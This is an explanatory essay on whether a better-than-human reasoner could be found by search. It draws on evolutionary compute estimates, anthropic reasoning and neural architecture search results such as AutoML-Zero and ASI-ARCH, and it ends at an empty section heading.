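AI Impacts doesn't think this kind of obstacle applies to superhuman intelligence, partly because AI systems already do many human-like tasks to some standard. This is a fair reply, although "a system that reasons better than people" resembles the hash string in that it describes a result without giving instructions for producing it. But a reasoner that is nearly correct may still reason fairly well, while even a small error in the file gives a completely different string.

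Known cases offer little basis for estimating the share of good designs, because humans are the only clear case of very broad ability in nature. *General intelligence*, an article on the concept, adds that nobody knows whether breadth and human-like performance go together in minds built very differently from human minds.

### The cost of blind trials

Suppose that a fraction p of designs succeeds and that a search tries N of them at random. The chance of finding at least one success is

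1 − (1 − p)^N

For small p, this reaches 50 per cent when N is about 0.69/p. Suppose each trial takes 10²¹ operations (single additions or multiplications), roughly what it took to train a leading language model in 2019.

For comparison, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4 in 2025. This is among the largest published estimates for a single model, though developers may have since used more without disclosing it.

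| Share of designs that succeed | Trials for even odds | Operations | Multiple of Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | about 690,000 | 7 × 10²⁶ | 1.4 |
| 10⁻⁹ | about 690 million | 7 × 10²⁹ | 1,400 |

One large company could pay for the search in the top row, but probably nobody could pay for the one in the row below. Nobody knows p to within even a factor of a billion. A p of 10⁻³⁰ would be just as compatible with an enormous number of designs, and the search would then take 7 × 10⁵⁰ operations.

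The amount of computation per trial is also a guess. A model trained with 10²¹ operations may be too small to show whether its design would eventually reason better than people. If every trial had to be as large as Grok 4's training, the search would require about 3 × 10³² operations even at p = 10⁻⁶. Real architecture searches use tests that need much less computation, at the risk of picking the wrong designs.

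### Searches that improve step by step

Blind sampling makes no use of information from failed trials. Suppose a design consists of 30 yes-or-no choices, and only one combination works. The chance that a random combination works is one in about 1.07 billion, or close to p = 10⁻⁹. If a design with 29 correct choices scores no better than a design with none, the searcher may have to try every combination. If each correct choice improves the score by itself, the searcher can test the choices one at a time, with two trials for each. The choices may also come in groups that improve the score only when every choice in the group is correct.

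| How the choices work together | Trials needed, at most | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| One group of 30 | 1.07 billion | 1.1 × 10³⁰ |
| Two groups of 15 | 65,536 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Three groups of 10 | 3,072 | 3.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Thirty separate choices | 60 | 6 × 10²² |

Every row has the same number of designs and the same share of successes, but the amount of searching needed varies by a factor of about 18 million, depending on whether a partly correct design scores better than a wrong one.

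The table assumes exact scores and groups that don't affect each other. In practice, a correct choice may improve the score by less than the random variation between training runs. A search can also get stuck at a design that no single change improves, even when a very different design would be much better.

Gradient descent works because partial improvements can be measured. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights, and no one could have found useful values for them by guessing. Training found such values in about 3 × 10²³ operations because the slope of the error indicated which way to change each weight. For Nim, weights that would play well exist, but following the slope doesn't lead to them.

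Evolution can't have found the human genome by brute force either. A genome of that length has about 10^1,800,000,000 possible forms, while *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) cites a very rough estimate by Eric Baum that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have existed on Earth. But Baum's calculation leaves out other planets, and Earth might be a lucky success among a vast number of failures.

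### What evolution's success implies for engineers

The roboticist Hans Moravec compared intelligence to flight, which birds, bats and insects had demonstrated long before people built aircraft. The philosopher David Chalmers reasoned that if evolution could produce human intelligence by a mechanical process, people can probably produce it too, and before long.

Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two versions of this reasoning. According to the *argument from problem difficulty*, a problem that blind evolution could solve can't be extremely hard for engineers. According to the *argument from evolutionary algorithms*, people will soon have enough computing power to repeat the relevant part of evolution in software. Both arguments depend on the assumption that human intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve.

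The argument from problem difficulty also requires evidence that engineers are good at this kind of problem, and that evidence can't come from evolution. Shulman and Bostrom add that someone with enough confidence in engineers doesn't need the evolutionary argument.

Engineers can build designs that evolution can't easily reach. In his MIRI essay, Yudkowsky points out that natural selection never produced animals with steel bones or wheels for limbs, because no easy series of small changes leads to them, yet people build skyscrapers and cars. Evolution's failure to produce a better reasoner than humans is therefore weak evidence that no such design exists. But evolution also has advantages over engineers, who can't yet build a living cell from raw chemicals.

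Even if the argument succeeds, it only gets as far as human-level intelligence. Going further depends on there being headroom.

### Why observers always find that evolution succeeded

Shulman and Bostrom describe two possibilities. In *Non-hard Intelligence*, a smooth path of small improvements leads from primitive nervous systems to human-level brains, and evolution follows it on most planets with life. In *Hard Intelligence*, workable designs are rare, no smooth path leads to them, and human-level intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life.

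Every civilisation that looks into its own history will find that evolution produced intelligence, whether that was likely or unlikely, because planets where it failed have nobody to notice. This is an *observation selection effect*. The probability of the observation is 1 under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is also 1, and the fact that humans evolved doesn't help to choose between them.

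Not everyone reasons this way. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the disagreement with a story in which God tosses a fair coin, then creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails. Each person is in a numbered room, and you find yourself in one of the first ten.

Under the *Self-Sampling Assumption* (SSA), you reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, such as everyone God created. If the coin landed heads, all of them are in the first ten rooms, but if tails, only one in a hundred is. So if you learn that you are in one of those rooms, the probability of heads is 100/101, or about 99 per cent.

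Under the *Self-Indication Assumption* (SIA), your existence also favours hypotheses with many observers. Before you see your room number, tails is a hundred times as likely as heads. The room number then favours heads by a hundred to one, which returns the probability of heads to 50 per cent.

Applied to evolution, SIA strongly favours Non-hard Intelligence, because it would produce about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many observers like us as Hard Intelligence would. Even if all other evidence made Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion times as probable as Non-hard Intelligence, a follower of SIA should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that Hard Intelligence is false. Shulman and Bostrom accept that people may object to drawing such a strong factual conclusion from almost no evidence. SIA also implies that anyone who gives any chance to a world with infinitely many observers like themselves must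 become certain that they live in such a world.

Under SSA, by contrast, the details of Earth's history matter.

### Octopuses, crows and the timing of evolution

Observers must have ancestors that evolved intelligence, but other branches of life need not have evolved it. So if abilities related to intelligence evolved more than once, that is evidence that they weren't extremely hard to evolve.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a primitive nervous system. Octopuses later developed large nervous systems, memory and tool use. Crows, whose last common ancestor with humans lived about 300 million years ago, also use tools. Without training, a crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose last common ancestor with humans lived about 100 million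 years ago, are a third example.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the path from the earliest nervous systems to brains like these was probably not extremely hard. They also name several ways in which luck could still be hidden:

- An octopus's brain may work in a way that evolution couldn't easily extend to human-level reasoning, much as a chess program's method doesn't extend to other tasks.
- All these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, and neurons may have been very hard to evolve. The ancestor may also have had some less visible feature that made large brains possible later.
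- Human-level intelligence itself evolved only once, so there could have been a very hard step after the level of crows and elephants.

The absence of a second species with human-level intelligence is weaker evidence of such a step than it looks. Humans filled the niche of dominant tool user and drove many species extinct, perhaps before any competitor had time to evolve.

In slides on the same subject, Shulman gives three possible readings of the animal evidence. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve, the step up from chimpanzees, crows and octopuses may be hard, or the common ancestor's brain may have been unusually easy to extend. Either of the last two would make it harder to repeat the process in software.

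The physicist Brandon Carter noted that humans took about as long to evolve as the Earth stays habitable, though nothing in biology obviously links the two periods. If intelligence usually took much less time to evolve, humans would probably have appeared earlier. Carter therefore thought it likely that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable, and that it evolved in time on Earth by luck.

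But the same reasoning limits how many lucky steps there can have been. A *hard step* is one whose expected waiting time is longer than the habitable period. The chance of completing n such steps in time t is proportional to tⁿ. Suppose the Earth is habitable for 5.5 billion years in total and 1.1 billion are left. Among planets that complete all the steps before time runs out, the share that finish as early as Earth is

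(4.4/5.5)ⁿ = 0.8ⁿ

This probability is 21 per cent for seven steps, the figure Robin Hanson found. It falls to about 1 per cent for 20 steps and about two in ten billion for 100. An evolutionary history that needed hundreds of lucky breaks would therefore very probably have finished much closer to the end.

The model limits the number of hard steps but can't show how hard each one was. Hanson compared the steps to locks of different difficulty that someone has to pick within an hour. Among those who succeed, the hard locks all take about the same time on average, even if one would normally take a million years. A single hard step could still make intelligence extremely rare.

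Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one hard step has occurred in the six million years since humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor. If there were five hard steps and the last one produced humans, the chance that any of the other four also fell in that period is about half a per cent. One hard step could still have occurred after the chimpanzee level, though, and it could be the one AI researchers most need to reproduce.

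A dead end would not show up in the timing. Most planets might quickly evolve a type of nervous system that can't develop into a human-level brain, and that type might then crowd out better ones. Shulman and Bostrom think engineers could get stuck in a similar way, although people can abandon an approach and start again more easily than evolution can.

### How much computation evolution used

Whether people could repeat evolution depends on how much computation it would take. Shulman and Bostrom count only the computation done by neurons, because programmers already have electricity and don't need to reinvent the chemistry that powers cells. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. If each has 100,000 neurons, as a fruit fly does, insects have 10²⁴ neurons in total. Shulman and Bostrom multiply this by ten to include other animals.

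Simulating one neuron takes about 1,000 operations a second in a very simple model. Coarser models need as little as one operation, while the most detailed need about 10¹⁰. To get through a billion years in a single year, the computer has to run a billion times faster than life. The most detailed model therefore requires

10²⁵ neurons × 10¹⁰ operations × 10⁹ = 10⁴⁴ operations per second.

Shulman and Bostrom estimate that simulating the evolution of nervous systems in one year would take 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The low end appears to be about a thousand times too low, since even one operation per neuron per second would require 10³⁴. The fastest supercomputer in 2012 performed 10¹⁶. Computers were then becoming ten times faster about every 6.7 years, so another century at that rate would bring them only to the bottom of the published range.

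A designed search could avoid much of evolution's waste. Natural selection doesn't specifically favor intelligence, and often selects against it because large brains use energy and take longer to mature. Much of evolution goes into other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites, and mutations that have always been lethal keep occurring. Shulman and Bostrom say that avoiding such waste might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and that they have no good basis for choosing among these figures. The argument from evolutionary algorithms might need a reduction of as many as 30 orders of magnitude.

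Ajeya Cotra made a similar estimate in a 2020 report that forecast when AI would transform the economy. Sempere (2022) quotes her calculation in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*. She assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at a time and that the average one performed about 10,000 operations a second, roughly as many as a nematode worm. Together they performed about 10²⁵ operations a second, which comes to 10⁴¹ operations over roughly 10¹⁶ seconds.

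This was the largest of six biological yardsticks in her report. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* also describes a *lifetime anchor*, the computation a human brain performs while it matures. At Cotra's figure of 10¹⁵ operations a second, 30 years of brain activity comes to about 10²⁴ operations.

| Quantity | Total operations |
|---|---|
| One human brain over 30 years | 10²⁴ |
| Training Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ |
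| Blind search, even odds, p = 10⁻⁹ | 7 × 10²⁹ |
| Evolution, Shulman and Bostrom, published low end | 3 × 10³⁸ |
| Evolution, Cotra | 10⁴¹ |
| Evolution, Shulman and Bostrom, high end | 3 × 10⁵¹ |

The computation a brain does in a lifetime is 17 orders of magnitude below Cotra's figure for evolution, mainly because the two figures measure different things. A child is born with a brain whose basic design evolution already found, so the lifetime figure leaves out the search for an architecture. The evolutionary figure includes that search, but also a great deal of selection for legs, eyes and digestion.

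Sempere worries that Cotra's figure may be too low, because evolution had a physical world to test animals in and a programmer would have to simulate one. In the discussion of *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, a commenter replied that the search might consist of simple games played for a very long time. By Cotra's numbers, if simulating the surroundings took no more computation than simulating the neurons, each animal's share would be 10,000 operations a second, which is enough for a small grid game but not for the flow of water around a worm.

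Shulman and Bostrom also expect an artificial environment to work better than a copy of nature, because its designers could reward abstract reasoning directly. Testing robots in the real world would avoid the computation needed for simulation, but repeating important stages of evolution might then take millions of years.

Ahuja and Schmidt (2023) note in *Revisiting the evolution anchor in the biological anchors* that some readers use Cotra's figure as an upper bound on the computation needed. This is correct only if Earth was a typical planet. If intelligence evolves on one in a million planets with life, a search that had to repeat evolution would need about 10⁴⁷ operations to have a reasonable chance of success.

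Cotra's overall forecast, centred on the 2050s, had lost credibility by 2026, when Scott Alexander wrote in an essay on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast that it no longer seemed plausible. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* cites John Crox's finding that Cotra underestimated the annual growth of effective computation, which combines spending, hardware prices and better algorithms. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* is harsher. It argues that the difficult part was estimating how much computation general AI requires, and that Cotra got this badly wrong.

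Even after rapid growth in computing power, Grok 4's training used about 200 trillion times fewer operations than Cotra's estimate for evolution, so people who expect general AI soon must expect a search much more efficient than evolution's. Steven Byrnes goes further and rejects evolution as a model of how people will develop general AI.

### How the space of possible minds is arranged

The search for a better reasoner would be easier if good designs lay close to existing ones, with visible improvements along the way. In online discussions that MIRI hosted in 2021, which also included Christiano, the AI researcher Richard Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether this is so.

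Yudkowsky thinks that many difficult tasks depend on the same deep patterns of problem-solving. For example, he thinks it would be hard to build a system that drives red cars very well but isn't close to driving blue cars well, even if it has never seen a blue car. On this view, a search for strong performance at science is likely to find abilities that work far beyond science. But Yudkowsky regarded GPT-3 as a huge collection of shallow memorised patterns, and suspected that adding more layers would not be enough to produce a general reasoner.

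Ngo sees a continuous spectrum between memorising patterns and general intelligence. In a written case he shared with Christiano and colleagues, he argued that a system can memorise ever more patterns only by starting to understand them abstractly and to infer some parts from others. If the patterns come from the real world, he wrote, the system gradually builds a model of it. Yudkowsky agreed that this happens, but did not agree that systems like GPT-3 could continue until they generalised as well as people do from as few examples.

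Ngo also disputed Yudkowsky's use of humans and chimpanzees as evidence that design matters enormously. He argued that their brains are too similar, and the two species diverged too recently, for there to have been a major change in the underlying algorithm. Like Hanson, he attributed the difference in ability mainly to learning from others, though he thought larger brains also contributed.

Ngo then imagined a species with a chimpanzee's general intelligence that was as well adapted to abstract reasoning as chimpanzees are to physical survival. He claimed this species would be superhuman at scientific research. If he is right, a better reasoner may need little more general intelligence than some animals have, as long as it is adapted to a different set of problems. He admitted the thought experiment was strange, and no one has a way to test it.

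Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who funds research on AI risk, summarised Yudkowsky's view as the idea that there is a "pit of generality" in the space of possible systems. On this view, more computing power may at first bring steady gains, but at some point a system goes over the edge of the pit and then improves extremely quickly.

Tallinn found the comparison with chimpanzees persuasive but wondered why humans had stayed at the edge. Evolution seems to have made little further progress for about 100,000 years, while people slowly accumulated knowledge. Tallinn took this and AI's slow progress through the human range at board games as evidence of a limit on how steeply capability could rise. Yudkowsky answered that natural selection may have stopped favouring further gains before humans had gone far enough past the edge. He called AlphaGo's loss of one game to Lee Sedol the best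 argument for slower progress.

*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* also attributes the human jump to culture. Humans improved rapidly once they overcame the obstacle to passing on what they learned, because evolution had left so much potential unused. AI developers don't face the same obstacle, so the human case would not show that designs in general have a threshold where ability jumps.

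These views differ mainly about how much warning a search would give, and less about whether a better architecture can be reached. If Ngo is right, each improvement in design should show up in test results. If there is an edge, it may be hard to tell from test results how near it is, but a small change in design could bring a large gain. Both views differ from the hash function case, where a search gets no guidance. Yudkowsky also accepted that evolution could not have produced GPT-3, so engineers had already reached a part of the space that natural selection could not.

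### Whether humans are near the minimum

Bostrom's threshold version relies on culture changing faster than evolution. The first farms appeared about 12,000 years ago, which is 0.2 per cent of the time since humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor. Even if humans crossed the threshold when the species first appeared, some 300,000 years ago, the figure is only 5 per cent. Natural selection therefore had little time to push people far beyond the threshold.

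This reasoning avoids the observation selection problem because it assumes that a species crossed the threshold and concerns only how far past it that species is likely to be. It also explains why a better reasoner might be possible even though none has evolved. The earliest birds were probably poor fliers, and it would have been wrong to conclude from them that better flight was impossible.

But if Ngo is right that humans got ahead mainly by learning from each other, the threshold they are near may be one of social learning rather than reasoning. We could then infer little from it about how human reasoning compares with the best possible. Hands, long childhoods and living in large groups probably mattered too, so an animal that reasoned better than people but lived alone under water might never build anything.

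Beth Barnes, another participant in the discussions, suggested a version in which humans might be the least intelligent species whose ability varies enough within each generation for culture to accumulate. A larger population then produces more exceptional people, so the best of them could be well above the minimum even if the average person is not. Ngo thought that the best humans can't differ much from the rest, because all humans belong to one interbreeding species. Barnes replied that chance differences in development might still make the range wide.

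Human-level reasoning could also be nearly the most that any brain can do, even if it is the least that a technological civilisation needs. That would be a remarkable coincidence, so the threshold version is some evidence for the existence claim. It doesn't show how hard a better design is to find, because a species can be just above the minimum whether the next improvement takes one small change or thirty changes made together.

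## How hard it is to discover an architecture automatically

Computer scientists have also searched for better designs, on a far smaller scale than evolution did. These searches are more direct evidence on the reachability claim, because we know roughly what resources each one used and what it found. In *neural architecture search*, a program proposes designs for neural networks and scores each design by training it or estimating how well it would do once trained.

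### One cycle of a search

Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, divide a search into the first three of these parts, and the budget makes a fourth:

- The *search space* is the set of designs that the procedure is able to propose.
- The *proposal method* chooses which of them to try next.
- The *score* is the number that the search tries to raise. It is usually a *proxy*, a cheap measurement that stands in for the quality people want, such as a small model's accuracy after a short training run.
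- The *budget* is the available computation, which limits how many designs the search can try and how long it can train each one.

In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) searched for a convolutional network that could sort the tiny photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, into ten classes. Each layer could have a filter height and a filter width of 1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels, and 24, 36, 48 or 64 filters. That makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 options per layer and 64¹⁵, or about 1.2 × 10²⁷, possible 15-layer networks, before counting the possible connections between layers.

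A second, small neural network, the controller, made the proposals. One cycle had four steps:

1. The controller picks the options one at a time, from the first layer to the last. Each choice can depend on the earlier ones.
2. The program builds the network and trains it on 45,000 images, going through them 50 times.
3. It tests the network on 5,000 other images. The reward, R, is the best accuracy from the last five passes, cubed.
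4. It adjusts the controller's weights so that choices that led to a high reward become more likely.

Ordinary gradient descent doesn't work for the last step, because a filter is either 3 or 5 pixels wide and the accuracy has no slope between the two. The program instead changes each controller weight in proportion to

(R − b) × the slope of the log-probability of the choices made,

where b is a running average of recent rewards. Suppose b is 0.78. A design with an accuracy of 94 per cent earns 0.94³ = 0.83, so the controller becomes more likely to make those choices again. A design with 90 per cent earns 0.73, so it becomes less likely to. Cubing the accuracy turns a gap of 4 points into one of 10.

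The search tried 12,800 designs and roughly matched human experts. Its best design, after some tuning of the training settings, had an error rate of 3.65 per cent. The best comparable network designed by people had 3.74 per cent, but a newer one, DenseNet-BC, had 3.46 per cent in the same comparison.

It did this after trying about one design for every 10²³ possible 15-layer designs. A search that tries so few can succeed only if good designs are common in its search space or if the scores of poor designs help it find better ones.

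### From 800 GPUs to one

Zoph and Le's search ran on 800 graphics processors (GPUs) at once. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey, says it took two weeks, while a table in *Searching for A Robust Neural Architecture in Four GPU Hours* (2019) lists 21 to 28 days. The total was therefore between 11,200 and 22,400 GPU-days.

The search spent most of that time training networks that it then discarded. *Weight sharing* avoids training each design separately. Suppose a network has ten layers with two options each, which makes 1,024 designs. The program builds one large network that contains both options for every layer, so each design is a path through it. Each training step picks a path and updates only the weights on that path. Afterwards, the program can score any design by running its path with the shared weights. According to Li and Talwalkar, the procedure takes about as much computation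 as fully training a single design.

*Searching for A Robust Neural Architecture in Four GPU Hours* reports that by 2019 a search on CIFAR-10 took about five hours on one GPU. The network it found had an error of 2.93 per cent and 3.3 million weights, compared with 37.4 million weights in Zoph and Le's best network. GPU time had fallen by a factor of 50,000 to 110,000 in three years, though this ignores differences between the chips.

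### Random search as a rival

Researchers had usually credited such results to clever methods for proposing designs. Li and Talwalkar tested this by choosing designs at random instead. Some earlier papers had made the same comparison, but with only a few random designs, such as one or eight.

They tried two versions. One trained every random design briefly, kept the best quarter, trained those four times as long, and so on. This tested more than 300 designs in two GPU-days. The other combined random choice with weight sharing. The table compares both with two leading methods, ENAS and DARTS, on predicting the next word in the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text. The measure is *perplexity*, where lower is better. A perplexity of 56 means the network is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 56 equally likely words.

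| How the design was found | Perplexity | Search cost (GPU-days) |
|---|---|---|
| ENAS, as published | 56.3 | 0.5 for its first stage |
| ENAS, same design retrained by the DARTS team | 58.6 | |
| DARTS | 55.7 | 2 |
| Random choice, stopping poor designs early | 56.4 | 2 |
| Random choice with weight sharing, first run | 55.5 | 1.25 |
| Random choice with weight sharing, second run | 56.5 | 1.25 |
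| By hand, with a richer output layer | 54.4 | |

Random choice did about as well as the specialised methods, and two runs of the same method differed by more than most of the methods did from each other. People designed the best network in the table, although its output layer would probably have improved the automatic designs too. Li and Talwalkar also found that none of 12 recent papers on new search methods had published everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

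If random choice does this well, good designs must be common in the search space. Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) explain in *AutoML-Zero* that researchers had made them common by building the spaces from sophisticated layers that experts had already designed. The early successes of architecture search are therefore mostly evidence that people knew which components to include, and they provide little evidence about whether a machine could find a good design in a space that nobody had prepared.

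### A search that starts from arithmetic

Real and colleagues removed most of that preparation. They searched through short programs made from 65 mathematical operations that people typically learn by the end of high school, such as multiplying a list of numbers by a constant. They left out derivatives and every concept from machine learning. Each program had three parts: one set up its memory, one made predictions and one learned from the right answers. All three were empty at the start.

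The search imitated evolution. In each cycle it deleted the oldest program in the population, picked ten others at random, copied the best of them and usually made a random change to the copy. The change could insert or remove an instruction, alter one of an instruction's inputs, or rewrite a whole part of the program. The test problems were so small that one processor core could evaluate 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second. At that speed, the 10,000 processes in the main experiment would evaluate about 10¹³ programs in five days.

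Good designs were now very rare. Even for fitting a straight-line relationship, one of the easiest problems in statistics, only about one random program in 10⁷ matched a standard method. For another simple task, as few as one in 10¹² did. Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on the straight-line problem, and its advantage grew as the problems got harder, until random search found no good programs.

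In one experiment, evolution rediscovered a two-layer neural network and *backpropagation*, the standard way of calculating the slopes for gradient descent. The team had allowed only operations that such a network needs and had fixed the length of each part of the program. In another experiment, evolution could use many more operations, and the task was to tell pairs of CIFAR-10 classes apart. The best evolved program classified 84.06 per cent of new images correctly, compared with 82.22 per cent for an ordinary two-layer network tuned with the same amount of computation.

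The evolved program also adjusted its learning to the task. In 8 of 30 runs with few examples, evolution added random noise, which helps prevent memorisation. It never did so when examples were plentiful.

These results are at the level of early, textbook neural networks. The search space couldn't express convolution, which every competitive image network of the time used, and the search had to discover each layer of a deeper network separately. Still, random search had left open whether a search could find good designs as rare as one in a trillion, and the experiment shows that it can find some of them if partial progress improves the score.

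### Clune's case for leaving the design to machines

*AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) proposes automating much more than the architecture. An AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, would produce general AI by learning as much of the design as possible. It would need to search for architectures, learning algorithms, and the environments in which the systems learn. Clune considers the environments the least understood part and probably the hardest.

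Clune expects learned architectures and learned learning algorithms to replace hand-made ones, and his first argument is historical. Until about 2012, programs for recognising images relied on hand-written detectors for edges and textures. Then networks that learned their own detectors overtook them, and the same happened with speech and translation.

Clune's second argument is about the alternative, building a general AI by hand. He lists dozens of parts it might need, such as memory, planning and curiosity, and suspects that many more are undiscovered. Each part comes in several variants, and a variant that works well with some parts may fail with others. Even 40 parts that can each be included or left out give about 10¹² combinations. He doubts that small research teams that publish a few papers a year are suited to putting such a machine together.

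Clune also calls evolution an existence proof, and says that learning everything is the only approach we can be certain works. Because of the observation selection effect, evolution's success is weaker evidence that we could have enough computation for such a search, and Clune calls the amount evolution used unfathomable. He thinks an AI-GA is more likely than hand design to produce general AI first, but he is highly uncertain.

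The historical argument is the best of the three, though architecture has followed the trend less clearly than image recognition did. When Clune was writing, architectures found by search algorithms held the records on CIFAR-10 and the larger ImageNet collection. But people invented the transformer, which has dominated language modelling since 2017.

Clune also argues that no amount of self-play at Go will produce a system that can drive, write poetry or do science, because the board and rules stay the same. He sees self-play as a first example of a program generating its own lessons, and thinks the missing step is to generate new kinds of lesson.

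### Language models as architects

A language model can propose a design by writing the code for it, so the search isn't limited to a fixed set of options. DeepMind's AlphaEvolve applies this idea to programs in general, using automatic tests to evaluate a language model's proposals. *Large Discovery Models* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that such methods work especially well when the feedback is reliable and easy to repeat.

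*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-ARCH, a system that applies the idea to a part of language models. In a standard transformer, the attention mechanism compares the tokens (words or pieces of words) of a text with one another, so a text twice as long takes about four times the work. With *linear attention* methods, the work only doubles, usually with some loss of quality. ASI-ARCH looked for improvements on one of these methods, DeltaNet.

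In each cycle, one language model reads about earlier designs and the most relevant entries from a digest of about 100 research papers. It then writes the code for a new design and the reasons for it. Checks reject copies of old ideas and faulty code. The system trains the design, repairs the code if training fails, and compares the result with similar designs to work out which change helped. The next cycle uses these conclusions.

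| Stage | Weights per model | Training text | Designs tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 20 million | 1 billion tokens | 1,773 | 1,350 passed |
| First check | 340 million | 1 billion tokens | about 150 | 105 counted as state of the art |
| Final check | 1.3 billion | 15 billion tokens | 5 | best gained 0.97 points |

The whole project took about 20,000 GPU-hours, or about $40,000 at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The final check measured accuracy on 14 tests. DeltaNet averaged 51.04 per cent, Mamba2 (a strong human-designed competitor) 51.38, and the best new design 52.01. These averages are the basis for the claim that the new design gained nearly three times as much over DeltaNet as Mamba2 did.

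The gain over DeltaNet was smaller on new tests, which matter most for general ability. The best design beat DeltaNet by 1.52 points on the eight tests that had guided the search, but by only 0.25 on the six that had not. Across all five finalists, the average gains were 0.77 and 0.29 points, respectively.

The finalists also trained 18 to 32 per cent more slowly than DeltaNet and needed at least 40 per cent more memory. In the time a finalist took to train on 15 billion tokens, DeltaNet could have trained on 18 to 22 billion. Xu and colleagues do not compare the designs at equal training time in their main results.

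Two shorter reruns with a different language model followed a similar course, which makes it less likely that the first run was lucky. The same team ran them, so they are not an independent check. Rules drawn from the system's 105 designs also improved three other types of network, by 2.05, 0.35 and 0.14 points, which is better evidence that the system had learned something.

### The limits people set

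A critic can say that people do the important work in all these searches by deciding what each search can generate. This is plainly true of Zoph and Le's search, which chose from a menu. AutoML-Zero searched a far wider range of programs, but they could handle only one example at a time, which ruled out useful techniques that work on many examples together.

A language model that writes code can express any network, but Yu and colleagues distinguish between what a search could express and what it can effectively reach. A language model tends to propose designs that resemble its training data and any papers it has been given. In ASI-ARCH, a language model traced the origin of each design idea, attributing 51.7 per cent to human papers, 38.2 per cent to the system's own experiments and 10.1 per cent to original thought. Among the 105 best designs, it attributed 6.6 per cent of ideas to original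 thought.

*Structuring Open-Ended NAS* (Sakuma, Yoshimura and colleagues, 2026) found a similar bias in the ideas that an earlier system had drawn from papers. About 70 per cent of the ideas for extracting features from images involved attention, the fashionable method of the period. The paper's remedy is to sort ideas into categories and draw from the categories evenly. By the formula for blind trials, a category with 1 per cent of the ideas has a 63 per cent chance of being tried within 100 trials. With 20 categories drawn from equally, the chance rises to 99 per cent.

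One architecture search improved on earlier ones by 0.84 to 2.35 points on three small image datasets. People still chose the main categories, though, so the search could not find an idea that fit none of them.

How serious this is depends on what building a better reasoner requires. If recombining and adjusting published ideas is enough, a search that relies on human papers may be the quickest way to find one. If it requires a principle nobody has thought of, the low share of original ideas is a bad sign. Neither possibility by itself counts against the reachability claim, because the claim allows people and machines to share the work.

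### Trials that are expensive, and trials that are too small

Zoph and Le spent between 21 and 42 GPU-hours on each design, and ASI-ARCH spent about six in its exploration stage. These trials take so little compute because the networks are tiny. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes six operations per weight per token. By this rule, an ASI-ARCH exploration run took about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ operations and a final run took about 1.2 × 10²⁰. Training Grok 4 took roughly four billion times as many operations as the exploration run and four million times as many as the final run.

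Researchers therefore have to judge large systems by testing small ones, and small trials can rank designs wrongly. Li and Talwalkar took the best designs from four searches and trained each for 300 passes through the data, then for 3,600. After 300 passes, their perplexities were nearly equal, between 63.8 and 64.0. After 3,600, they ranged from 55.5 to 56.5. A design that had tied for second finished last, and the one that had been last finished second. These trials differed only in training length, and a difference in system size could matter more.

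ASI-ARCH gives some idea of how often small gains persist in larger models. Of the roughly 150 designs tested in models 17 times larger, about 105 still did better than the existing methods. At the next size up, one of the five finalists did no better than DeltaNet on the tests that had guided the search.

We should expect some loss even if size makes no difference, because the highest of many scores is usually partly due to luck. Each test in the exploration stage had 500 questions, so a score near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 2.2 points.

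Searches usually test many designs at a small size and only the best ones at a larger size. Testing all 1,773 designs with 340 million weights would have taken about 17 times as much computation as the exploration stage did. The second round of testing catches designs that looked good only when small, but the search has by then discarded any design that looked poor when small and would have been excellent when large. If the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems appears only in large systems, a staged search may discard the designs it is meant to find.

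### Choosing a score

A search for a better reasoner needs a score that measures reasoning on unfamiliar tasks, and the search will exploit any difference between the score and that ability. In AutoML-Zero, for example, when Real and colleagues scored programs on a single task, evolution produced a program with the answers written into it. With 100 tasks that each required different answers, this no longer worked, and evolution found a program that learned.

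This suggests answering the objection by scoring each design on so many different tasks that learning is the easiest way to do well. That approach worked for simple regression problems, which a computer can generate without limit. Nobody can produce varied reasoning problems as easily, although puzzle collections such as ARC-AGI are attempts to supply them. A task also stops being unfamiliar once a search has used it to select designs, which may be why ASI-ARCH's gains shrank on the six new tests.

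One of ASI-ARCH's precautions against false success was to reject any design whose training error was more than 10 per cent below DeltaNet's. A language model can get an impossibly good score if a faulty design lets it see the words it is supposed to predict. The rule makes sense when only small improvements are expected, but it would also have rejected a real improvement of that size.

A third of ASI-ARCH's score came from a language model that rated how elegant, efficient and new a design was. The other two thirds measured performance on a scale that flattened out at high values, so after about 900 trials the language model's ratings had a growing influence on which designs survived. Xu and colleagues intended this, to encourage variety, and measured performance kept improving. But for a much longer search, it would be important to know whether the designs it rates highly also reason better.

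### When the route doesn't lead uphill

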